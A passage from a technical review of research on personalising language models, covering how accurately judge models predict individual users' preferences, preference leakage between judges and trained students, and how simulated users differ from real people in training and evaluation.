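Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for feedback, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly selected conversations, it rose only to 50.7%. Training on the selected conversations raised Qwen3-4B's win rate from 37.9% to 46.1%, whereas SFT on the logged replies lowered it to 18.9%. Imitating those replies was unlikely to help, because they came from older ChatGPT models and many had disappointed their users.

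These gains are in general quality. The personalisation tests used simulated users with fixed tastes, such as a preference for concise, casual summaries. Qwen3-4B beat its untrained version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges with such a user, and in more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference switched to its opposite, the model soon reversed what it had learned. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries, so its follow-ups as the user were probably clearer and more consistent than those in WildChat.

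## Can a model judge what a particular person would prefer?

FSPO's labels, RLPA's response reward and ALOE's scores all come from a judge model that assesses how well a reply suits the user described in a persona. Researchers can check whether other people who read the same persona agree with the judge, as Wu and colleagues did for ALOE's scores. To find out whether the judge is right about a person, however, they need to give it a description of a real person and compare its verdict with that person's own choice.

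### Predicting recorded choices

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) ran the second check on four datasets. The judge read a persona based on a real person, then chose between two answers. The table shows how often each model's choice matched the person's recorded answer. Guessing would match half the time.

| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
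|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text fits the author of a Reddit post | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply a participant preferred | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | An American's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversation | A reader's response to an upsetting news article | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

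GPT-4 averaged 72.5% across the four datasets, but 65% without Personal Reddit. Dong and colleagues doubt that Personal Reddit tests personalisation at all, because one of the two texts openly reflects the persona. If a persona mentions outdoor activities, it is easy to choose "I love hiking" over a remark about watching films indoors.

They blame most of the failures on personas that contain too little information relevant to the question, which they call persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, is little help in guessing their favourite drink. The news articles posed a further problem because most readers respond to grim news in much the same way.

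The personas contributed little even to the 72.8% accuracy on PRISM. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with only one fact about each participant, their religion, and GPT-4 was right in 723 of 995 cases, compared with 720 of 991 with the full persona. They explain that one of the two replies in PRISM is often plainly better, so a judge can predict the choice without information about the person who made it. In OpinionQA, where neither answer is better in general, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.8% when it was given only the religion. The full persona did raise Command R+'s accuracy on PRISM by about five points.

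### Keeping only the confident labels

Dong and colleagues then asked the judge to rate its certainty from 1 to 100 along with each choice, and counted a rating of 80 or more as confident. GPT-4's results were:

| Dataset | Share of confident choices | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 46% | 94% | 95% |
| PRISM | 12% | 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 80% | 60% |
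| Empathetic Conversation | 1% (four choices) | 100% | 59% |

Dropping the uncertain choices raised accuracy by at least 17 points on PRISM and OpinionQA, but it also removed most of the data. At PRISM's retention rate, about 1,200 of 10,000 labelled pairs would remain.

The remaining pairs are also the easy ones. When GPT-4 was given only a PRISM participant's religion, it still made 92 choices with high confidence, and 88% of those were correct. In pairs like these, one reply is so much better that nearly any persona would lead to the same label. A model trained on them would learn what makes a reply good for most people, and most of the pairs on which Tom and Ines disagree would be discarded.

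The filter worked more as intended on OpinionQA, where GPT-4's confident choices fell from 480 to 10 when it was given only the person's religion. But the filter needs a judge whose confidence reflects its accuracy. GPT-3.5's confident answers on OpinionQA were slightly less accurate than its others, and Command R+ was confident about only two of its 3,015 answers. Letting the judge declare a tie didn't solve the problem either, because the models rarely did.

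### Agreeing with other readers of the persona

For 300 of the OpinionQA questions, Dong and colleagues also hired three people per question to read the persona and guess the answer. The majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4's answer was right 62.3% of the time. Among their confident answers, GPT-4 got 38 of 48 right and the human majority got 30 of 42. Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 surpassed people on these, but with so few cases the gap could easily be due to chance.

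So GPT-4 could have replaced the hired readers with almost no loss. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was a good judge, because the readers were wrong about more than a third of the answers, and a judge that always agreed with them would have been wrong just as often.

Both kinds of check appear in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026). Their judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of human raters on 90.1% of reply pairs (kappa 0.80). The raters saw the same user profiles as the judge. Li et al. also used GPT-OSS-120B to label synthetic preference pairs, then trained small models on those pairs to predict the choices of real PRISM participants. The trained models had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.72, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.71 before this training.

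The labels also depended little on whose profile the model was given. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo labelled the pairs once with profiles drawn from real social media posts and once with invented ones, and 87.2% of the labels were the same. They think this happened because they had to reduce the profiles to categories such as age and gender to match PRISM's format, which removed most of the individual detail.

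Judge models also don't always agree with people about which facts about a user are relevant. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) took facts about users from real WildChat conversations and asked human annotators and models which of them should affect the reply to a new message. The three annotators each considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between 40% and 60%. The average kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. Adding more models to a panel of judges would therefore make its verdict more confident, but not much closer to what people think.

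The same annotators compared personalised replies with generic ones and found 54.6% of the personalised replies no better. Every judge model rated the personalised replies higher than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only about 0.37. Some models favoured replies that explicitly mention a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", but the annotators hardly cared. Models that wrote such phrases more often also tended to rate them higher as judges, though with only five models this pattern is tentative. The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so the study can't show what the WildChat users themselves would have preferred.

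### Where accuracy stands now

Several later tests used individuals' own choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduced PersonalRewardBench, which contains choices by 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The benchmark includes only pairs on which five judge models disagreed strongly, which removes most cases where one reply is plainly better. Scores are therefore lower than in Dong and colleagues' tests and not comparable with them.

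| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowing nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with the user's demographics | – | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with selected earlier choices by the user | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, knowing nothing about the user | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a persona and earlier choices | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained as a reward model on everyone's choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |

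Demographics didn't help Llama 3.3 70B at all, whereas the user's earlier choices did. The best method in the table uses no information about the individual and is trained on thousands of real people's choices. This suggests that much of what looks like personal taste in these datasets is taste that users share.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each participant talked to four chatbots and ranked them. GPT-4o then predicted each ranking from the transcripts and the participant's demographics, stated values and own description of how an AI should behave. It identified the favourite in 40.1% of cases. Guessing would give 25%, and participants' ratings matched their own rankings 68.8% of the time, so GPT-4o's accuracy was about a third of the way from chance to participants' consistency with themselves.

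Their other measure, Kendall's $\tau$, allows a rough comparison with two-way choices. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-4o's average of 0.22 means it ordered about 61% of pairs as the participant had. Participants compared with themselves averaged 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, so a judge of individual taste can't be expected to reach 100%.

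The overall strengths of the four chatbots, as estimated from GPT-4o's rankings, had a correlation of 0.99 with those estimated from the human rankings. But GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two. Participants only slightly preferred the chatbot fine-tuned to their own past preferences over the one fine-tuned on everybody's. That comparison matters most for personalisation, and a judge that is good at identifying generally better chatbots isn't much help with it.

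The evidence for newer models is less direct. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points that mattered to the user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark treats the first reply as the preferred one, but nobody asked the users which they liked. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with an accuracy of 72% to 76% depending on the subject, while the other two models scored between 65% and 74%.

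In the main test the judges were given no information about the user, so their scores can't have come from personalising. The rejected replies must have been worse in ways anyone could notice. The human ratings support this, with the preferred replies averaging 4.9 or more out of 5 for helpfulness in nearly every group, and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Ma, Gao and colleagues nevertheless describe the two kinds of reply as differing only in how well they suit the user. When they added the user's raw history to the prompt, the judges' accuracy fell.

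*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (October 2026) checks how consistently a current judge, GPT-6 Luna, chooses between answers on behalf of simulated students. Each comparison was run with four prompts, and the judge chose the same answer under all four in only 54% to 55% of comparisons, though chance alone would give 12.5%. It also favoured whichever answer came first, by 0.24 to 0.48 in log-odds. With no other reason to choose, it would pick the first answer 56% to 62% of the time.

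### Why a stereotype can score well

Accuracy is a poor test for stereotyping, because a judge with too little information scores highest by stereotyping. Suppose 65% of the people who fit Tom's persona would prefer the short answer about bread and 35% the long one. A judge that always picks the short answer is right 65% of the time. A judge that picks the short answer for a random 65% of these people and the long one for the rest preserves the variety in the group, but is right only $0.65^2+0.35^2=54.5\%$ of the time.

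The more accurate judge labels the data as if everyone like Tom preferred the same reply. DPO then keeps strengthening the model's preference for that reply, although the true 65/35 split justifies only a mild one.

Studies of "digital twins", in which a model answers new survey questions as a particular real person, have measured this flattening. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given detailed information about a person scored 0.748 for accuracy, twins given only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Accuracy here is based on how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so answers near the middle of the scale tend to score well. Always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.197, which corresponds to about 4% of the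 variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's do.

Suchecki and Florès's synthetic survey respondents had a related fault, in that their answers followed their demographic attributes much more closely than real people's do. A judge that relies too heavily on "night worker with children" will likewise predict preferences that are too similar for everyone who fits that description.

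More detailed information about a person can improve a model's predictions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that one set of agents built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. A score of 1 means predicting people's answers as well as their own answers from two weeks earlier did. Adding survey answers raised the score to 0.86, while agents given only demographics scored 0.74. However, these agents were predicting survey answers, and knowing someone's opinions on public spending may not help much in predicting how they want a recipe explained.

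### Preference leakage

A judge may also be biased towards a particular trained model. Researchers have long known that judge models tend to favour text they wrote themselves (self-preference). In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated a less obvious bias, in which a judge favours another model's text because that model learned from the judge's output.

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B both as generators of training data and as judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of Mistral-7B by SFT, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training, so that no other model's style was already present. Each judge compared the trained models in pairs on two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

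Let $W(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$. The preference leakage score for two models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left[\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right],\qquad A(i,j)=\frac{W(i,i)+W(i,j)}{2}.$$

$A(i,j)$ is the average of the two judges' verdicts on $i$'s student, so the score measures how far each judge rates its own student above that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average for each student is 50%. Each fraction is then (60 − 50)/50 = 0.2, and the score is 20%.

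| Models compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students were equally good, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. The measure compares two judges, so it can't detect a bias that both share, such as a preference for the same layout. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair.

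Leakage was greater when the judge was more closely related to the model that generated the training data. For Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of the generator's text in the training data, and even a small share produced some.

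The score was 23.6% after SFT but only 5.2% after DPO, so the type of training seems to matter a great deal too. But the two experiments also used different data. In the DPO experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of existing replies, and the first stage of training used text written by people. The lower score may therefore reflect the difference between learning from a model's choices and learning to write like it. ALOE's students did both, because GPT-4o wrote all their training replies.

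Self-preference can't explain these results, since the judges weren't reading their own text and couldn't recognise their students' text. They did about as well as guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify it. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three generators had taught a student was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had clearly picked up distinctive features. Rewriting the replies to neutralise their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking a judge whether it knows where a text came from therefore doesn't protect against leakage.

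Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on more subjective ones. The experiments didn't involve personas, but how well a reply suits Tom is a very subjective question, so leakage may be higher there too.

### One model in every role

ALOE shows how the errors can add up when the same model generates, labels and grades:

1. GPT-4o writes Tom's persona and plays him, so Tom behaves as GPT-4o expects a tired nurse to behave.
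2. GPT-4o writes the reply that the data records as preferred. The reply contains GPT-4o's guess about what such a person wants, in GPT-4o's style.
3. The student learns both the guess and the style.
4. GPT-4o reads Tom's persona again and grades the student. The style earns credit through preference leakage, and the guess earns credit because the grader would have made the same one.

The error in the guess may well be the larger one. In the earlier example, 65% of people like Tom want the short answer, but GPT-4o might predict that they all do. An untrained student that gives short and long answers equally often would suit half of these people, and GPT-4o would also score it at 50%. If the student always gives the short answer after training, GPT-4o would score it at 100%, although it would suit only 65% of these people. The measured gain would be 50 points when the real gain is 15.

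A grader from another company would give less credit for style, but it wouldn't correct the guess about what nurses want if it made the same guess itself. The high agreement between models in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that this would often happen.

Using one model for several jobs can also hide mistakes. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to recognise whether a text matches an author's personal style. Qwen2.5-72B helped construct the pairs of texts, then scored both texts in each pair with an explanation. If the scores contradicted the constructed label, they discarded the explanation as unfaithful. In some of those cases, the label may have been wrong.

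### The case for model labels, and what improves them

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gives the usual argument for judge models, which is that they are cheap, consistent and easy to use on a large scale. GPT-6 Luna's results cast some doubt on the consistency, but the cost advantage is enormous. A company that can't ask its users what they prefer would hire annotators to guess, and by 2024 GPT-4 could already guess about as well as annotators.

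FSPO's human study suggests that imperfect labels can be good enough. The labels are least trustworthy when the judge makes the same mistake about everyone of a certain type, because more data then only reinforces that mistake in the trained model.

A simple remedy for the judge's preference for the first answer is to show it each pair in both orders, as Singh and colleagues did. The user's earlier choices are more useful to the judge than demographics. For preference leakage, Li and colleagues tested several remedies on replies that people had already compared, with GPT-4 judging students trained on its own output. Without a remedy, GPT-4's rate of wrongly favouring its students was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting them. The gap was 18.3 points with a warning in the judge's prompt and 18.7 with paraphrased replies, while asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to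 15.6. Only adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points.

Human annotations helped with one part of the judge's task, deciding which facts about a user are relevant to a message. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these annotations, the share of its selected facts that most annotators considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the five untrained models in their comparison, reached 37%. Before training, Qwen3-4B selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question, but after training it left this out. Training reward models to predict which reply the annotators would prefer was less successful, with a correlation of only about 0.3.

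Judge models do much better when they don't have to guess what the user wants. Given the list of points that mattered to each user in Personalized RewardBench, a judge model favoured the same reply as the human ratings in 97.5% of pairs. Checking a reply against "no more than three steps, and nothing that needs a second trip to the shop" is far easier than working out from Tom's job and family that he would want this. The obvious way to get such a list is to ask the user, and the participants in PRISM-X would probably not have minded being asked. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 on average when it used preferences they had deliberately told or shown a system, and at 53 when it inferred them from things such as their demographics or chat history.

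## Simulated users compared with real people

Even if a judge model predicted exactly which replies Tom prefers, a language model would still be writing his messages. If those messages are longer, more patient and more informative than the real Tom's, the chatbot is trained on a user who is easier to help than the real one. Several research groups have compared simulated users with people by giving both the same chatbots and tasks.

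### One customer service agent, 451 people and 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares real people with simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer, and then 31 different models, while keeping the agent (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks the same.

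The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose models were easier customers than people were. GPT-4o, which wrote the users' messages in ALOE, differed from people as follows:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

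Simulated customers often gave their name, email address, order number and order date in the opening message, whereas a person would typically just ask for help with a return. People sometimes called the agent's behaviour ridiculous, while simulators politely suggested trying something else. PersonaGym adds noise that imitates people's typos and missing details but not their bad temper.

Zhou and colleagues combined these behaviours, the agent's success rates and the users' ratings into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. GPT-4o-mini, which simulated RLPA's users, scored 72.1, and the much more capable GPT-5 scored 72.4. Prompting GPT-5-mini with instructions based on these findings made some of its behaviour more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

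The human customers were also acting from written instructions. Someone with their own flight at stake would probably be even less patient, so the real gap may be larger.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that some tasks were easier for an agent with simulated users than with real people, and others were harder. They chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks so that a GPT-4o agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants the agent averaged 45.2%, but the differences on individual tasks were larger. The agent succeeded 39.0% of the time with participants on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers was 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers.

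Some of that last difference is probably luck. Seshadri and colleagues based the difficulty levels on five attempts per task, and five attempts at a task with a true success rate of 20% will all fail about a third of the time.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of Standard American English, at 39.4% against 50.6%. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, although only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The simulated success rates were also less accurate for AAVE speakers, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers.

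Evidence on how long simulated users persist is more mixed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that a model trained on real users' messages is better at ending conversations than a chatbot playing a user. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o playing a user without a detailed profile took 8.8 turns to produce a document, compared with 6.9 for people, but it took slightly fewer turns than people on maths problems.

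### Ranking assistants

A simulator could write unrealistic messages and still identify the better chatbot. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rated the results. GPT-4o then played the users with the same assistants and gave its own ratings. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups, each covering one assistant at one difficulty level or with one type of document.

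The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Detailed user profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70, and shortened GPT-4o's maths messages from an average of 89.5 words to 23.5. People's messages averaged 15.5 words.

This is good evidence that simulators can help developers choose between assistants. But Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a real person's conversation, including how that person wrote, asked for clarification and gave feedback. An invented persona is not based on such a record. Adding profile information also made GPT-4o worse at following the instructions about how the user interacts.

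Individual users are harder to reproduce. Among pairs of people who worked with the same assistant on the same document topic, 78.5% rated the interaction differently, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. A simulator can predict the average rating well without predicting which users were satisfied.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with real people. They had GPT-4o rank four chatbots based on each participant's transcripts. They also had it play the participant in new conversations with the same chatbots and then rank them.

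| GPT-4o's task | Participant's favourite identified | Pairs in the participant's order |
|---|---|---|
| Read the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| Hold its own conversations as the participant | 32.3% | 56% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

GPT-4o had the same information about the participant in both cases, so replacing the participant's messages with its own removed about half of its advantage over guessing, in addition to any loss from errors in its judgement. The simulated users were more alike than real people are, and they chose different topics from those people chose. People also tended to prefer chatbots that acted like a friend, but the simulated users did not.

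Overall, the simulated users still ranked the four chatbots in the same order as people did. The chatbots' estimated strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with those estimated from human rankings, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four chatbots.

### Keeping a simulated user in character

Simulated users can also drift from their personas. A simulated patient with depression may cheer up after one kind sentence, and a simulated student may adopt whatever learning style the teacher prefers. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated users to keep to their personas.

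They measured drift in three ways, each with a judge model:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the user's messages that fit the persona.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share that contradict none of the user's earlier messages.
- Q&A consistency tests whether questions about the user get the same answers from the conversation as from the persona.

The first of these is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t),$$

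where $P$ is the persona, $r_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds them consistent and 0 otherwise. A user can do well on one measure and badly on another. Gemma-2-2B, playing patients, scored 0.98 for line-to-line consistency but only 0.67 for prompt-to-line consistency. It kept to its story, but often not to the persona's.

Abdulhai and colleagues then reversed the usual setup by keeping the chatbot fixed and training the simulated user, Llama-3.1-8B. They used PPO with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. PPO did better than both SFT and the offline method KTO for all three kinds of user. The last column of the table shows the untrained scores from the paper's earlier comparison of models with the reported gains applied.

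| Simulated user | Consistency before training | Reported gain | Implied consistency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 58.5% | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 20.6% | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 37.6% | 0.90 |

By this calculation, out-of-character messages fell from 38% to about 2% for the chat partner and from 34% to 10% for the patient. Consistency also stayed high in long conversations. The judge seems adequate for this task, since it agreed with human raters about 80% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

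The reward used by Abdulhai and colleagues treats every departure from the persona as a fault. If a simulated user's persona is impatient and he asks on a day off why yeast needs warmth, the judge may mark his question as inconsistent. Real people contradict themselves even within one session, as some *PRISM-X* participants did when they rated one chatbot highest but ranked another first. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that people change their minds and that their method may penalise this.

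The reward also doesn't distinguish a believable person from a caricature. A simulated Tom who brings up his night shifts and his impatience in every message would score perfectly. This is a serious fault for personalisation, because the chatbot would never need to work out anything about him.

*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations to refine the profiles of its simulated users. It simulates a conversation from a draft profile, compares it with the real one, and has a reasoning model revise the profile to reduce the differences. The reward for the simulated user then covers how human a message sounds, whether it follows from the conversation, and whether it fits the profile.

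### How the simulator's errors reach the trained assistant

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on how far an unrealistic simulator can mislead training. Let $\delta_i$ be the average difference between the real and the simulated user's probabilities for the next message at turn $i$, added up over all possible messages. It is 0 if they behave identically and 2 if they never write the same thing. For a conversation of $H$ turns,

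$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

where each $J$ is the total reward the same assistant can expect with that kind of user, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one turn. An early error counts for more because it changes the rest of the conversation. If a simulated user accepts a bad edit that a person would reject, every later message concerns the wrong document. With the same error $\delta$ at every turn, the sum is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten.

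This worst case assumes a reward at every turn, as in RLPA. If there is a single reward at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows only linearly with the number of turns.

The simulator is calibrated by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the user's side of existing conversations. Given the task, the correct answer, the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply, it learns to reproduce the user's next message. It then stays fixed while the assistant trains with GRPO. In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B was the simulator and Gemma-3-4B was the assistant. The document score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text.

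| Training of the assistant | Document editing (BLEU) | Maths tutoring (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| RL on fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| RL with an uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| RL with a calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

For editing, live practice with the uncalibrated simulator made the assistant worse than no training. Calibrating the simulator recovered the loss, but the final score was only 0.8 higher than with training on fixed conversations, which is within the variation between runs. The 2.2-point gain from calibration in maths could also be noise. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a bad simulator can do harm than that a calibrated one works better than fixed conversations.

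Wang and colleagues describe calibration as matching human behaviour, but they calibrated on conversations from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that also played the user. The experiment therefore shows the effect of making a small simulator more like a large one. If the large model is also too polite and forthcoming, the small one learns the same behaviour.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, and the others were the same model instructed to play a user. In the human study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side. WildBench tests the assistants' replies in stored conversations with real users. The figures are win rates against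 the untrained assistant.

| Simulated user in training | WildBench | Human study |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 59.9% | – |
| The same, with persona descriptions | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the ordinary simulator had no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, so it had evidently learned to handle one cooperative simulated user. Personas helped on WildBench, but Suh and colleagues didn't test that version on people, and their personas were brief instructions, for example to be impatient.

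Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant further gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator to 32 billion parameters raised its WildBench result to 75.0%. However, fine-tuning on real messages doesn't guarantee a realistic user in every setting. UserLM-8B, the model from *Flipping the Dialogue*, was also trained on WildChat but scored only 62.0 for similarity in Zhou and colleagues' customer service tasks. It sometimes introduced itself as the agent instead of playing the user.

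Suh and colleagues rewarded general quality rather than fit to an individual's taste, so their study doesn't measure personalisation. FSPO did improve replies for real people, and it avoided much of the problem by learning from users' choices instead of their messages.

### Giving some synthetic conversations more weight

Developers can train more on a simulator's better conversations instead of improving the simulator. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) presents BOOST, a method that learns a weight for every conversation, original or synthetic. It alternates between training the model on the weighted mixture and adjusting the weights to improve the model's results on a small set of held-out original tasks.

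Synthetic conversations further from the original ones tended to receive less weight, even though closeness isn't the criterion for weighting. The correlation between distance and weight was −0.49 in a car sales task, −0.26 in a guessing game and −0.10 in web shopping. Even the strongest of these accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the weights, so closeness alone would be a poor substitute for the learned weights.

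Verma and colleagues also derived a bound that describes the trade-off between variety and relevance. Let $T$ be the number of turns the model needs to complete a task. With high probability,

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\;\le\;\sum_i w_iT_i\;+\;C\,H_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{K}{n_{\text{eff}}}}\;+\;\Delta,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The first term is the weighted average over the training tasks. In the second term, $C$ is a constant, $H_{\max}$ is the maximum number of turns, and $K$ grows as training moves the model further from its starting point. The last term, $\Delta$, measures how much the weighted tasks differ from the real ones. Adding synthetic conversations raises the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$, which shrinks the second term, but unrealistic ones increase $\Delta$. If 1,000 conversations have equal weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1,000. Dividing the weight equally among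 only the best 100 lowers $n_{\text{eff}}$ to 100 and makes the second term about 3.2 times as large, if $K$ stays the same.

The table shows rewards for one of the two training methods tested, when little original data was available. Higher is better, and the scales differ between columns.

| Training data | Guessing game | Car sales | Web shopping (Llama-3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1.01 | 26.73 | 0.24 |
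| Original and synthetic, equal weights | 1.01 | 31.08 | 0.23 |
| Original only, learned weights | 2.90 | 36.28 | 0.32 |
| Original and synthetic, learned weights | 3.46 | 40.92 | 0.40 |

Adding synthetic conversations with equal weights lowered the score, sometimes only slightly, in eight of the 14 combinations of task, model, training method and amount of data. With learned weights, synthetic data helped in every case where original data was scarce and in three of the six cases where it was plentiful. It hurt in the other three. Having Claude Opus 4.8 choose the weights worked badly, with a score of 19.94 on car sales, so a strong judge model couldn't replace the test on held-out tasks.

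Applying this to personalisation would require held-out conversations in which real people indicated their preferences, which developers lack. Even in these experiments, GPT-4 rather than people produced the original web shopping examples. Favouring conversations that resemble the available real ones could also remove the unusual users for whom personalisation matters most.

### Cues that real users may not give

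A personalised model has to learn about the user from their messages, but simulated users write messages that are unrealistically informative. A simulated user may mention his night shift, his children and the hour he has left, when a real user in the same situation would write "bread flat again". A model trained on the simulated messages can learn to adapt its replies only after the user volunteers such details, and the training does little to teach it to ask for them.

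A model trained on simulated users may also draw the wrong conclusion when a real user doesn't mention something. Suppose half of all users are in a hurry, and the others never claim to be. If 90% of simulated users in a hurry mention it within three messages, one who hasn't mentioned it by then has only a 9% chance of being in a hurry. If 30% of real users in a hurry mention it that soon, the chance is 41%. A model that had learned from the simulated users would therefore be too confident that a real user who hadn't mentioned being in a hurry had time for a long explanation.

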